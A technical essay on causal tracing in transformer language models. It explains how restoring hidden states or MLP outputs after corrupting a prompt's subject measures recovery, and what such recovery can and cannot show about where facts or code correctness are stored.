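# Causal tracing of facts and code correctness in transformer MLP layers: what recovery at a layer can and cannot show

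## Layers, hidden states and the idea of retrieval

Causal tracing is a method for finding which internal states of a language model matter for a given answer. An experimenter runs the model on an intact prompt and records its internal states, then runs it on a damaged version of the prompt and copies in selected states from the first run. If the right answer comes back, the copied states carried something the answer depended on. Meng, Bau and colleagues devised the method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to find where GPT models recall facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in. Other researchers have since applied it to model-written code, hoping to find the layers responsible when that code fails.

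Such an experiment measures recovery at each layer of the model, and recovery usually peaks at one of them. Whether the peak shows where the model stores the fact, or the ability to write working code, depends on what a single layer contributes and on whether a working program is something a model could retrieve at all.

### How a transformer builds a hidden state

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns each token a starting vector, called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector, and the updated vector is the token's hidden state at that layer. The model uses the last token's hidden state after the final layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. To produce longer text, it picks a token,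 appends it to the input and repeats the process.

A layer has two parts. Attention brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, and it is the only route by which one token can influence another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward block) transforms each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that came in. Meng and colleagues call the attention output $a$ and the MLP output $m$, so the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$ is

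$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Attention takes as input the previous layer's hidden states for tokens 1 to $i$. The MLP takes the current token's state with the attention output already added, though some models compute the two side by side. Designs have changed since 2022: Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, note that newer models typically handle word order inside attention and that many have an extra gating matrix in the MLP. The addition remains.

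Applying the equation repeatedly, from the embedding upwards, gives

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{l}\left(a_i^{(k)} + m_i^{(k)}\right)$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Restoring the hidden state after layer 15 puts back the embedding and the contributions of fifteen attention layers and fifteen MLPs, so a peak in recovery there does not isolate layer 15's contribution. Restoring only the MLP output $m^{(15)}$ puts back a single term of the sum, but the model computed that term from a clean input that all the lower layers had helped to build.

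The stream holds everything computed before, except what a later component has removed. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads remove information by adding the negative of what they take in. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model, about a hundred neurons have contributed for every dimension. One cannot tell from the sum alone which layer added what.

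### MLP layers as key-value memories

About two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters sit in its MLPs. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a reading of what those parameters do. Leaving out bias terms, an MLP computes

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^{\top})\,V = \sum_j f(x \cdot k_j)\,v_j$$

Each row $k_j$ of the first matrix is a key. The MLP compares the incoming vector $x$ with every key, and the function $f$, which in the simplest case sets negative numbers to zero, turns each result into a coefficient. The MLP then adds up the value vectors $v_j$, each weighted by its coefficient. It therefore adds more of a value vector to the residual stream when the corresponding key matches the input well.

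The algebra holds for any such network, but whether the keys and values mean anything has to be tested. Geva and colleagues did so on a 16-layer model with 4,096 key-value pairs per layer. They sampled 160 keys, found the 25 training passages that activated each most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key. In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly shallow, such as a shared last word. In higher layers they were more often topics, such as television shows. The values were harder to interpret. The researchers converted each value vector into a prediction of the next token and compared its top choice with the token that followed the key's strongest passage. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, and matched at most about 3.5% of the time in higher layers. That is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but it still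 means that most pairs did not match.

The "memory" in a layer is usually a blend of hundreds of partial matches rather than the output of one pair. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's pairs, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every pair in it.

To apply this picture to facts, researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). Retrieval then means that the vector the model computes from the subject's name matches keys in some MLP, and the values that come out represent properties of the subject, including its city. Attention later carries information about the city to the end of the prompt, where the model must produce the next token. Meng and colleagues hypothesised that the MLP lookup happens in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject. In their version,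 the key is the whole pattern of activity across an MLP's neurons, and the second matrix maps it to a value, so no single neuron has to represent a fact.

Later studies probed and edited MLPs on this basis, and *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) credits them with "strong empirical evidence that MLPs act as a locus of factual storage". The evidence fits the analogy with a database less well, even for facts. A database returns the same record however one phrases the query. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) followed 230 facts through 105 training checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model, using six question formats that included open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If all formats drew on one store, a fact the model could produce in one format should appear in any other format it had already mastered. In 47.9% of the testable cases,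 the fact did not appear on time. In other models, they found small sets of components whose removal impaired recall of a fact in one format but barely affected recall of the same fact in other formats.

### Total effect, indirect effect and recovery

The arithmetic of causal tracing comes from causal mediation analysis, which *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) brought to language models. The paper gives the example of a drug that causes headaches in some patients, who then take aspirin, which also acts on the disease. The drug's total effect on health includes the effect of the aspirin. The aspirin is a mediator, and the part of the drug's effect that passes through it is the indirect effect. In a language model, the input corresponds to the drug, and a neuron or hidden state corresponds to the aspirin.

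Some invented numbers show how this works in causal tracing. On the clean run the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.80. On the corrupted run the figure falls to 0.10. The experimenter repeats the corrupted run with one hidden state restored from the clean run, and the probability rises to 0.45. Then:

- total effect = 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70
- indirect effect of that state = 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35
- recovery = 0.35 / 0.70 = 0.5, or half the gap

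Recoveries at different layers can add up to more than one, because much of the same clean information passes through the restored states. Suppose that restoring the state one layer higher brings the probability to 0.52, a recovery of 0.6. The two recoveries then sum to 1.1. A single recovery can also exceed one. Elhelo and colleagues replaced the subject with placeholder characters, restored selected components, and report recovering between 69% and 102% of the lost accuracy.

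The size of an effect also depends on how it is measured. Vig and colleagues studied gender bias by measuring how probable "he" was relative to "she" after "The nurse said that". Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio from about 0.14 to 13.1, which they express as a proportional total effect of 92.6. That figure is not comparable with a difference between two probabilities. The experimenter must also choose the mediator, and each choice tests something different about the same model. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the options, from single neurons through MLP outputs to whole layers.

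Northeastern University's *Week 5*, a set of course notes on causal localisation, distinguishes two kinds of intervention. Damaging a component in a healthy run tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour, while copying a component's state from a clean run into a corrupted one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore it. Causal tracing is the second kind, and a state can be sufficient without being necessary if the model has another route to the answer.

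### One token against a whole program

Experiments on facts usually score one token. The prompt ends just before the answer, and the experimenter measures the probability the model gives to the answer, such as "Seattle". Code correctness can't be scored from a single token in this way, so the model writes a whole function, perhaps dozens or hundreds of tokens long, and the experimenter runs it against tests.

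The standard score is Pass@1, the share of generated programs that pass all of a task's tests on a single attempt. It belongs to a family, pass@k, that Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used with HumanEval, their set of 164 hand-written Python problems with 7.7 tests each on average. For each problem they generated $n$ programs, counted the $c$ that passed, and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts would succeed:

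$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

For $k = 1$ the expression in brackets is simply $c/n$. If 50 of 200 programs pass, the problem contributes 0.25.

Running tests works better than comparing a program with a reference solution, because a problem can have many correct solutions. For example, one HumanEval problem asks for the sum of the odd elements in even positions of a list. One correct solution loops over the positions and keeps those where `i % 2 == 0`. Another takes every second element with `lst[::2]` and never mentions `i`. Both pass the tests, though they look quite different. Changing the 0 to a 1 in the first solution makes it add up the wrong elements, even though it still matches the reference almost token for token.

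Pass@1 is also all-or-nothing, so a program that fails one test out of eight counts the same as one that does not run. *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore reports the average share of tests passed alongside pass@1.

Tests are an imperfect measure of correctness because they can pass wrong programs and fail correct ones. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold and found that Pass@1 dropped by up to 19.3%, because the original tests had passed wrong programs. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source Python projects, some tests failed correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and found that 35.5% had tests that required particular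 implementation details. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so many valid solutions failed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, the recommended replacement, are broken.

"Retrieving correctness" is therefore a much stronger claim than "retrieving a fact". For a fact, the key-value account predicts that the MLP will output something that makes "Seattle" more likely. But correctness is a relation between a finished program and a specification, and the program does not exist yet when the model processes the prompt. If restoring a layer raises Pass@1, the model may have regained the wording of the task or the name of a library function, which is close to an ordinary fact. The restoration may also have only removed a disturbance that was spoiling the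 syntax. Any of these would improve the score even if no state in the model represented "this program will be correct". The hypothesis that such a state exists and that later layers depend on it needs a separate test.

### Five meanings of "localised at layer *l*"

Even with the target settled, the statement that something is localised at a layer can carry at least five different claims.

| Claim | What would have to be true | Experiment that bears on it |
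|---|---|---|
| Present | The hidden state after layer *l* contains the information | Train a probe, a simple classifier, on hidden states |
| Used | Later computation depends on the information in that state | Change or restore the state and measure the output |
| Computed | The layer's own attention or MLP produces the information | Compare the layer's input with its output, and intervene on its output alone |
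| Stored | The layer's weights hold the association | Alter those weights, and matching sets in other layers |
| Best repaired | A change at layer *l* fixes the behaviour with least damage elsewhere | Attempt the same repair at every layer |

Vig and colleagues point out that a hidden state may contain a property by coincidence, with no bearing on what the model does. Information can also be present before it has an effect, as Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *From Parameters to Answers*. They asked a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model which continent a country is in, and isolated a direction in the hidden state that distinguishes requests about different countries. The direction grew stronger through the layers before changes to it began to affect the continent information that formed later. They also caution that a state can affect the answer because it contains the continent or because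 it directs later layers to the right knowledge, and that a change in the output does not by itself show which.

Because the hidden state is a running sum, the model can use information at a layer that did not compute it. Whatever layer 5 adds may still be in the stream at layer 20, so restoring the state at layer 20 can bring back the answer even if layer 20 did nothing to produce it.

A layer can also compute something that no weight stores. Wei and colleagues used made-up records such as "Kenya has marker dax" and asked the model for the first or second marker in the prompt. Some layers must select "dax", but the link between Kenya and "dax" exists only in the prompt. Much of programming is like this, since the task specifies the variable names and requirements.

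Weights that store an association may store it more than once. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, notes that large transformers can represent and process the same information redundantly across many components, and it treats localisation as a starting point for explaining a mechanism. Repair is tied even less closely to one location, because every layer adds to the same stream, so an edit can change the answer from a layer that had no part in the original computation. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. If they are right, a successful edit at one of those layers is not evidence that training put the fact there.

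## Restoring hidden states after noise on the subject

The conjecture that any middle MLP layer could hold any fact came from an experiment that Meng and colleagues ran mainly on GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. They number the layers from 0, so their layer 15 is the sixteenth. The experiment adds noise only to the subject's name and leaves the other words of the prompt intact.

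### Three runs on one prompt

The worked example is the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". GPT-2 splits "Needle" into two tokens, so the prompt has seven tokens, and the last token of the subject is "le".

In the clean run, the model processes the intact prompt. The experimenters record the hidden state of every token after every layer, 336 states in all, along with the probability of "Seattle".

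For the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens before the first layer:

$$h_{i*}^{(0)} = h_i^{(0)} + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \nu^2 I), \qquad \nu = 3\sigma_t$$

The asterisk marks the corrupted run, $i$ runs over the subject's tokens, and $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of token embeddings across a body of text. The noise has nine times the variance of the embeddings, so it makes up roughly nine-tenths of the variance in a corrupted embedding. The model then runs as usual. The tokens of "is in downtown" start with clean embeddings, but their hidden states are corrupted from the first layer on because attention brings in information from the subject. "Seattle" becomes less likely, though not impossible, since "is in downtown" still suggests a city.

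The last kind of run repeats the corrupted one, except that the experimenters overwrite the hidden state at one token and one layer with its clean value, then let all later computation proceed. They do this for each of the 336 states and average over ten draws of noise, for a total of 3,360 restorations for this short prompt.

Write $P[o]$ for the probability of the right answer $o$ in the clean run, $P_*[o]$ for its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o]$ for its probability in the corrupted run with the state of token $i$ at layer $l$ restored. The total effect and the indirect effect are then

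$$\mathrm{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o]$$

$$\mathrm{IE}\left(h_i^{(l)}\right) = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

The architecture fixes some recovery values in advance. Each token in GPT-2 attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so tokens before the subject have the same states in both runs, and restoring them changes nothing. The model computes its answer from the last token's final hidden state alone, so restoring that state brings back the clean prediction exactly. High recovery at the end of the prompt in the top layers is therefore unsurprising, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge.

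The architecture does not determine whether restoring the clean state at "le" will recover the answer. The subject's earlier tokens remain corrupted, and every later token can still attend to them. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers anyway, the restored state has outweighed the corrupted ones.

### Averages over a thousand facts

To find facts that GPT-2 XL knew, Meng and colleagues had it continue factual prompts from CounterFact, a dataset they built for the paper. They kept the texts in which the right object appeared before any other capitalised word, cut each text off just before the object, and sampled 1,000 of the resulting prompts. This is a fairly loose standard of knowing, since the model gave the right token an average probability of only 27.0%. The noise lowered that average to 8.47%. The paper reports this drop, the average total effect, as 18.6 percentage points.

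Prompts differ in length, so Meng and colleagues grouped tokens by role, such as last subject token or last prompt token, before averaging. Recovery was concentrated in two regions. The late site is at the last prompt token, in the upper layers. The early site, which they describe as a new discovery, is at the last subject token, in the lower and middle layers. They also restored the outputs of MLPs and attention modules separately, in groups of ten adjacent layers. Dividing each average indirect effect by 18.6 gives the share of the damage the restoration repaired.

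| What they restored | Where | Average indirect effect | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Last subject token, layer 15 | 8.7 points | 47% |
| Ten MLP outputs | Last subject token, window plotted at layer 17 | 6.6 points | 35% |
| Ten attention outputs | Last subject token | 1.6 points | 9% |
| Ten attention outputs | Last prompt token, window plotted at layer 32 | 8.0 points | 43% |

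The last row comes from the paper's appendix, which reports that this restoration raises the probability of the right answer to 16.5%. The shares overlap, so they are not separate parts of a whole.

One number in the appendix conflicts with the main text. According to the appendix, restoring the best single state, around layer 15, raises the average probability of the right answer to 15.0%. Starting from 8.47%, that is a gain of 6.5 points, but the main text gives a gain of 8.7, which would bring the probability to about 17.2%. The appendix also gives 15.0% for the ten-layer MLP window, where it fits the reported gain of 6.6 points. Most likely, the MLP number was mistakenly repeated in the sentence about single states, though it could also be left over from an earlier run.

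The discrepancy matters because the MLP window recovers about three-quarters as much as the hidden state if the state recovers 8.7 points, but just as much if the state recovers 6.5. The lower figure would make the case that MLPs are responsible for the early site stronger than the main text does.

### Ten layers at a time

Meng and colleagues found that restoring the output of a single MLP or attention module did almost nothing, so they restored MLP outputs in groups. They concluded that the decisive information accumulates across layers.

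This is unsurprising because the stream is a running sum. Restoring the output of one MLP adds a single clean term to the sum, which is otherwise still corrupted. The MLPs above it then take in that mostly corrupted stream and add corrupted outputs of their own.

Restoring the best ten-layer window raises the probability of the right answer from 8.47% to about 15.0%. If all ten layers contributed equally to this gain in log-odds, restoring one alone would raise the probability to only about 9.0%, an increase of roughly half a percentage point. The real contributions may be unequal, and some MLP outputs may help only in combination. But if one layer produced most of the gain for most facts, restoring that layer alone should have had a visible effect.

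The peak at layer 17 comes from restoring a window of ten layers, from 13 to 22, so it does not single out layer 17. That window covers more than a fifth of the model. Neighbouring windows share nine of their ten layers, which smooths the curve. If layer 20 alone produced all the recovery, the windows plotted at layers 15 to 24 would all contain it, and the curve would show a plateau ten layers wide. Many other distributions of the effect across layers would produce a gradual rise and fall with a peak near 17. The hidden-state peak at layer 15 comes from restoring a single layer, but the state there is a sum over all the layers below, so this peak does not isolate one layer's contribution either.

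### The severed-MLP test

The early site has a simpler explanation than factual recall. The noise destroys the identity of the subject, and the last subject token is the first position at which the model has processed the whole name. Restoring a state there may recover only the information that the prompt is about the Space Needle, and the model could then retrieve the city somewhere else.

The word order makes this a serious possibility. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the state at "le", the last token of "Space Needle", is the same whether the prompt continues with "is in downtown" or "opened to the public in". If MLPs do retrieve facts there, they must add properties of the Space Needle without any information about which one the prompt will require.

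Meng and colleagues tested the role of the MLPs with a further intervention. They first recorded the output of every MLP at the last subject token in the corrupted run. Then they restored one clean hidden state at that token, as before, but held all the MLPs above it at their recorded, corrupted outputs. After restoration at layer $l$, the state at a higher layer $k$ is therefore

$$h_i^{(k)} = h_{i,\,\text{clean}}^{(l)} + \sum_{j=l+1}^{k}\left(a_i^{(j)} + m_{i*}^{(j)}\right)$$

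where $m_{i*}^{(j)}$ is the frozen output of the MLP at layer $j$. The clean state can still travel up the residual stream, and attention can still read it and take it to later tokens. But the MLPs at that token can no longer do anything with it. In the language of causal mediation, this measures the effect along paths that avoid the MLPs.

Freezing the MLPs removed the effect of restoring states from the lowest layers, but preserved nearly all of the effect for states from higher layers. Somewhere in the middle, therefore, the MLPs turn a state that needs further processing into one that no longer does. Meng and colleagues place this transition at about layer 18 in GPT-2 XL. They found no such transition when they froze the attention modules at that token instead.

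This is better evidence for computation at the early site than the recovery peaks are. If the lower states only carried the subject's name to a lookup at the end of the prompt, freezing the MLPs at "le" should have made little difference. The evidence also does not rely on ten-layer windows, since each trial restores a single state.

The effect of freezing MLPs may also shrink at higher layers because fewer MLPs remain above the restored state to freeze, which would happen even if every MLP mattered equally. The comparison with attention partly addresses this concern, because the number of frozen attention modules shrinks in the same way. Freezing an MLP also replaces its normal contribution with a corrupted output computed from noise, which may push the model towards some other subject. Part of the loss at low layers could be due to this interference.

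Even if neither objection holds, the test does not identify what the MLPs compute. They might add "Seattle" to the stream, or they might rewrite the subject's name into a form that attention heads can use and leave other components to link it to Seattle. In either case, low states would depend on the MLPs and high states would not. Because the experimenters froze all the higher MLPs at once, the test supports a claim about a range of layers, not about any single layer.

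### The localised factual association hypothesis

These results led Meng and colleagues to hypothesise that several MLPs in the middle layers recall memorised properties of the subject at its last token, that their outputs add up, and that attention later copies the properties to the end of the prompt. They call this the localised factual association hypothesis, though a preprint version of the paper called it the localised knowledge hypothesis.

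The early site is localised by kind of module, range of layers and token, but the experiments support these three unequally. The evidence for the token is the contrast between the last subject token and its neighbours. To check that this contrast was not an artefact of where the noise stopped, the researchers also corrupted the token after the subject, and the early site stayed where it was but was somewhat weaker. The evidence for the kind of module is the difference between 6.6 and 1.6 points, together with the severed-MLP test. The evidence for the range of layers comes from broad windows and a gradual changeover.

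Causal tracing does not directly test whether MLPs store facts. Restoring a hidden state changes the activations but not the weights, so a trace can show that MLPs at some layers transform the subject's vector in a way the answer depends on. To argue that these MLPs store memorised properties of the subject, Meng and colleagues relied on the key-value reading of MLPs by Geva and colleagues and on their own later experiment, which rewrote the weights of one middle layer.

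### Facts that do not fit the average

The 95% confidence intervals separate both peaks in the averages from their surroundings, so sampling error does not explain the early site. The averages do not show how many individual facts follow the pattern. An average of 8.7 points could come from a thousand facts with similar traces, or from several hundred facts with strong effects mixed with others where the last subject token hardly matters.

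In the appendix, the experimenters also picked the best layer separately for each fact, still at the last subject token. Restoring a single state there raised the probability of the right answer to 19.5% on average, a gain of 11.0 points. That is 59% of the total effect, compared with 47% at layer 15. When they picked the best MLP window anywhere in each prompt, the average reached 23.6%, which is 81% of the total effect, compared with 35% for the window that did best on average. Part of each increase comes from selection, since the largest of many noisy measurements will be high by chance. Some of the best windows may also lie at the late site. Still, the gap for MLP windows is so large that the best place to intervene must differ a good deal from fact to fact.

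In one typical trace, the model recalls that Microsoft developed the file system NTFS, and the decisive MLP outputs are at the last letter of the name. In a very similar sentence about Windows Media Player, they are at "Windows" rather than at the last words of the name, though some of the information also seems to pass through attention at "Media". When the model recalls the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, "Mitsubishi" matters but "Electric" does not.

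"Windows" and "Mitsubishi" are each almost enough to determine the answer, so the model doesn't need the rest of the name. The hypothesis can easily accommodate these exceptions if it refers to the token at which the subject becomes identifiable, although that token is harder to pick out in advance.

In another exception, the model seems to rely on the word "Madame" when asked where Madame de Montesson died. A French title is a good clue to a place of death in France, so a model could use it without having memorised anything about her. In a low-confidence trace, no group of MLP outputs within the subject's name was decisive, and the model apparently guessed from the word "performing" in the prompt that the person played the piano. Both answers were right, so both prompts passed the test for known facts. The averages over the thousand facts therefore mix recall with an unknown number of correct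 guesses.

Restoring a clean state can make the right answer less likely than leaving the state corrupted. This happened for one of the subjects whose last token was not decisive, where the indirect effect at that token was negative. A clean fragment of a name next to a corrupted remainder may point the model to something else. Whatever the cause, an indirect effect cannot simply measure how much knowledge a state contains, because that amount could not be negative.

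In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran causal traces on GPT-2 XL for grammatical agreement as well as for facts. The thesis in their title is the key-value account of how models recall facts. They could not distinguish an early site from a late one in the traces for grammar, or in many of the traces for facts. They concluded that the division of labour between MLPs and attention is "not stable".

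They add that the observation also holds for averaged traces. This is hard to reconcile with the two clear peaks in the averages over a thousand facts, but the two teams used different prompts, and the model's confidence and the form of the subject's name could both affect the result. The disagreement is narrower than the title suggests. Niu and colleagues accept that different layers handle different phases of producing an answer, but they reject a fixed assignment of recall to the MLPs and copying to attention. The Mitsubishi and Montesson traces show that at least the position of recall is not fixed.

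### From GPT-2 XL to GPT-J

Meng and colleagues repeated the traces on two smaller GPT-2 models and on two larger models from the research group EleutherAI, GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters, 44 layers). They reused the same prompts, except where a larger model would have named a different object. The overall pattern was the same, with an early site at the last subject token, a large role for MLPs there, and attention dominant at the end of the prompt. In GPT-NeoX, hidden states just before the last subject token had negative effects on average, whereas in GPT-2 XL their effects were weak.

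In the larger models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, restoring attention outputs in the first few layers at the last subject token had a clear effect. The researchers suggested that attention might store more of the factual information in these models than in GPT-2.

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, used the severed test and reached a different view. They traced 501 facts that GPT-J predicted correctly, again with noise of three standard deviations and ten draws per fact. They measured each state's effect at the last subject token with everything running, then with that token's MLPs frozen, and then with its attention modules frozen. Freezing attention did not change the curve, while freezing the MLPs opened a large gap from the unfrozen curve that narrowed after layer 8.

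The two findings about attention are compatible. A hidden state restored after layer 3 already contains whatever attention gathered in the layers below, so freezing attention above that point cannot remove that information. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that attention in the first layers assembles the pieces of the name into one representation, which the MLPs then process. On that reading, the high recovery from early attention outputs reflects recognition of the subject, not storage of facts about it. The recovery peak alone is consistent with either account, so a second intervention was needed to favour one.

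The earlier paper used this test to pick a single layer for editing. The later paper used it on GPT-J to pick the whole range where the gap was large, layers 3 to 8, and described the MLPs there as playing a joint role. Treating the layers jointly fits the evidence better, given how little a single MLP output could restore in GPT-2 XL.

### Masked diffusion models

All the models so far generate text from left to right, so their state at the last subject token can't depend on the later words that specify which fact about the subject to recall. This constraint alone might explain why that token matters so much. Masked diffusion language models don't have it. They start from an output made up entirely of mask tokens, predict all the masked positions at once, fill in some of them, and repeat. Each token can attend to the tokens on both sides of it, so the state at the last subject token can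 depend on the rest of the prompt.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in two such models and a left-to-right counterpart of each. They compared LLaDA-8B, which was trained from scratch, with LLaMA-3-8B, and Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B, whose weights were used to initialize Dream. From a set of 1,209 facts compiled by Meng and colleagues, they kept for each model only those it predicted correctly in a single token. They added noise of three standard deviations to the subject, as Meng and colleagues had. For the diffusion models, they appended eight mask tokens to the prompt, added no noise to them, and read the answer at the first mask in one pass instead of filling in the masks over several passes as usual.

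Park and Jo calculate recovery separately for each fact and then average the percentages, whereas the table for GPT-2 XL divides one average by another. Suppose that restoration recovers 40 of 80 points for one fact and 2 of 2 points for another. Averaging the percentages gives 75%, but dividing the averages gives 51%. Averaging the percentages gives much more weight to facts with small gaps, whose ratios are unstable. For this reason, Park and Jo left out facts with a clean probability below 0.1 when they compared models at equal confidence.

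All four models had an early site at the last subject token, mainly in the MLPs of the lower to middle layers, and a late site dominated by attention. A model can therefore develop the early site without being constrained to read from left to right. LLaDA is stronger evidence of this than Dream, which could have inherited its early site from Qwen.

The peaks in the diffusion models were lower and more spread out. To test whether differences in confidence explained this, Park and Jo divided each model's facts into thirds by the probability the clean run gave the right answer. The table shows the peak recovery at the early site.

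| Model | Least confident third | Middle third | Most confident third |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B (left to right) | 72.6% | 65.4% | 85.9% |
| LLaDA-8B (diffusion) | 17.7% | 16.7% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (left to right) | 72.0% | 68.9% | 77.0% |
| Dream-7B (diffusion) | 33.6% | 34.1% | 52.6% |

In every model, the peak stayed in the same region for all three confidence thirds and was highest for the most confident facts. Park and Jo describe this as confidence sharpening localisation at a fixed site. But in three of the four models, the peak was slightly lower for the middle third than for the least confident third, so the effect is mostly limited to the most confident facts. The figures also measure the peak's height, not its width.

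In the older results, GPT-2 XL gave the right token an average probability of 27.0%, while the averages for these four models ranged from 45% for Dream to 71% for LLaMA. If higher confidence also raises peak recovery in GPT-2 XL, its modest average recovery may be partly due to the many facts it was unsure of, including those it guessed.

Confidence did not explain why recovery was lower in the diffusion models. Among facts with a clean probability between 0.4 and 0.5, peak recovery was 78% in LLaMA and 14% in LLaDA, and 77% in Qwen and 35% in Dream. The gaps were smaller for facts above 0.9, where peak recovery was 86% in LLaMA and 49% in LLaDA, and 93% in Qwen and 67% in Dream. Park and Jo conclude that diffusion models spread factual recall over more layers and positions.

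Bidirectional attention could also explain the lower peaks, because it spreads the noise on the subject to every other token from the first layer on, including those before the subject. Restoring a single state then leaves more damaged states in place, so recovery might fall even if the model's recall were just as concentrated.

Park and Jo checked the location on the diffusion models with two other methods. One estimated the importance of each MLP output from gradients. The other set the MLP outputs in a ten-layer window at the last subject token to zero and measured how far the right answer fell. Both ranked the layers much as causal tracing did, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.98. The gradient result contrasts with that of Meng and colleagues, who tried a related method, integrated gradients, on GPT-2 XL and got scattered maps that highlighted neither the last subject token nor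 the middle MLPs. But they looked at individual prompts, while Park and Jo averaged over many facts and then over ten-layer windows, and both steps smooth out scatter.

These checks make it less likely that the early site is a by-product of adding noise and restoring states. They do not settle whether recall in diffusion models is more spread out, because a rank correlation compares only the order of the layers, not the height or width of a peak.

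## How recovery changes with the corruption, metric and window

Park and Jo checked their diffusion models without adding noise, by setting MLP outputs to zero. Their check doesn't show how much the noise contributed to the peaks in GPT-2 XL. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, studied GPT-2 XL again and varied how they corrupted the prompt, how they scored the answer and how many layers they restored at once. They found that the height of the MLP peak depends heavily on these choices.

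### Noise against another real subject

Instead of adding noise, an experimenter can replace the subject with another. "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" becomes "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of", and the right answer changes from "Paris" to "Kyoto". Both prompts must have the same number of tokens so that every clean state has a counterpart in the corrupted run, which makes suitable prompts harder to find. Zhang and Nanda assembled 145 pairs from the datasets of Meng and colleagues and used each pair in both directions. GPT-2 XL gave the right token an average probability of 49.0% on these prompts, compared with 27.0% on the original thousand prompts.

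Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompts either with noise or by swapping the subject, restored MLP outputs at the last subject token in windows of 3, 5 or 10 layers, and compared the recovery curves. The curve peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise but barely peaked with a swapped subject. The peak with noise was two to five times as high, and the contrast appeared with both of the metrics they used for facts. Both curves were also high in the first three layers, but they set that part aside because the first MLP in GPT-2 strongly affects the output on any task.

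One likely reason for the difference is that the two corruptions remove different information. Noise removes almost everything about the Eiffel Tower, including that it is a building and a landmark. The swap keeps whatever the tower has in common with the temple, because the model computes that in the corrupted run too. Restoring this shared information changes nothing, so any measured recovery comes from information that distinguishes Paris from Kyoto.

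The swap also makes all the corrupted states at the temple's name favour Kyoto, and a few clean MLP outputs have to outweigh them. Noise gives no other city that kind of support. If these explanations are right, the lower peak better measures how much the middle MLPs contribute to the choice of city, because the higher one also reflects general information about the subject.

Swapping sometimes sharpens the curve instead of flattening it. Zhang and Nanda also gave GPT-J short arithmetic problems and restored one MLP at a time at the last token. For addition and subtraction, swapping the numbers produced peaks up to four times as sharp as those from noise. For multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same results. Readers therefore can't correct a noise-based result by assuming that noise exaggerates every peak.

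### States the model never meets in training

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise also disrupts the model's computation. The noise makes an embedding about 3.2 times its usual length and points it in a direction that matches no word's embedding. GPT-2 rescales vectors before each attention module and MLP, so the first layer receives a vector of ordinary length that consists mostly of noise. The layer was not trained on such inputs, and its output may disrupt later layers. Restoring a clean state can then raise the probability of "Paris" either by supplying information about the subject or merely by removing this disruption.

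Their direct evidence comes from a different task and a smaller model, GPT-2 small, which has to complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified the attention heads (parallel units inside an attention module) that produce the answer. The last step depends on "name mover" heads, which attend to a name and copy it. On clean prompts, these heads gave "Mary" 0.58 of their attention on average.

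When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the name mover heads behaved normally and attended to the other name. When they added noise to it instead, the heads split their attention almost evenly between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). They then restored the heads that largely determine where the name movers attend, which closed the whole gap after the swap (a recovery of 1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). Noise had apparently damaged something else that the name movers depend on.

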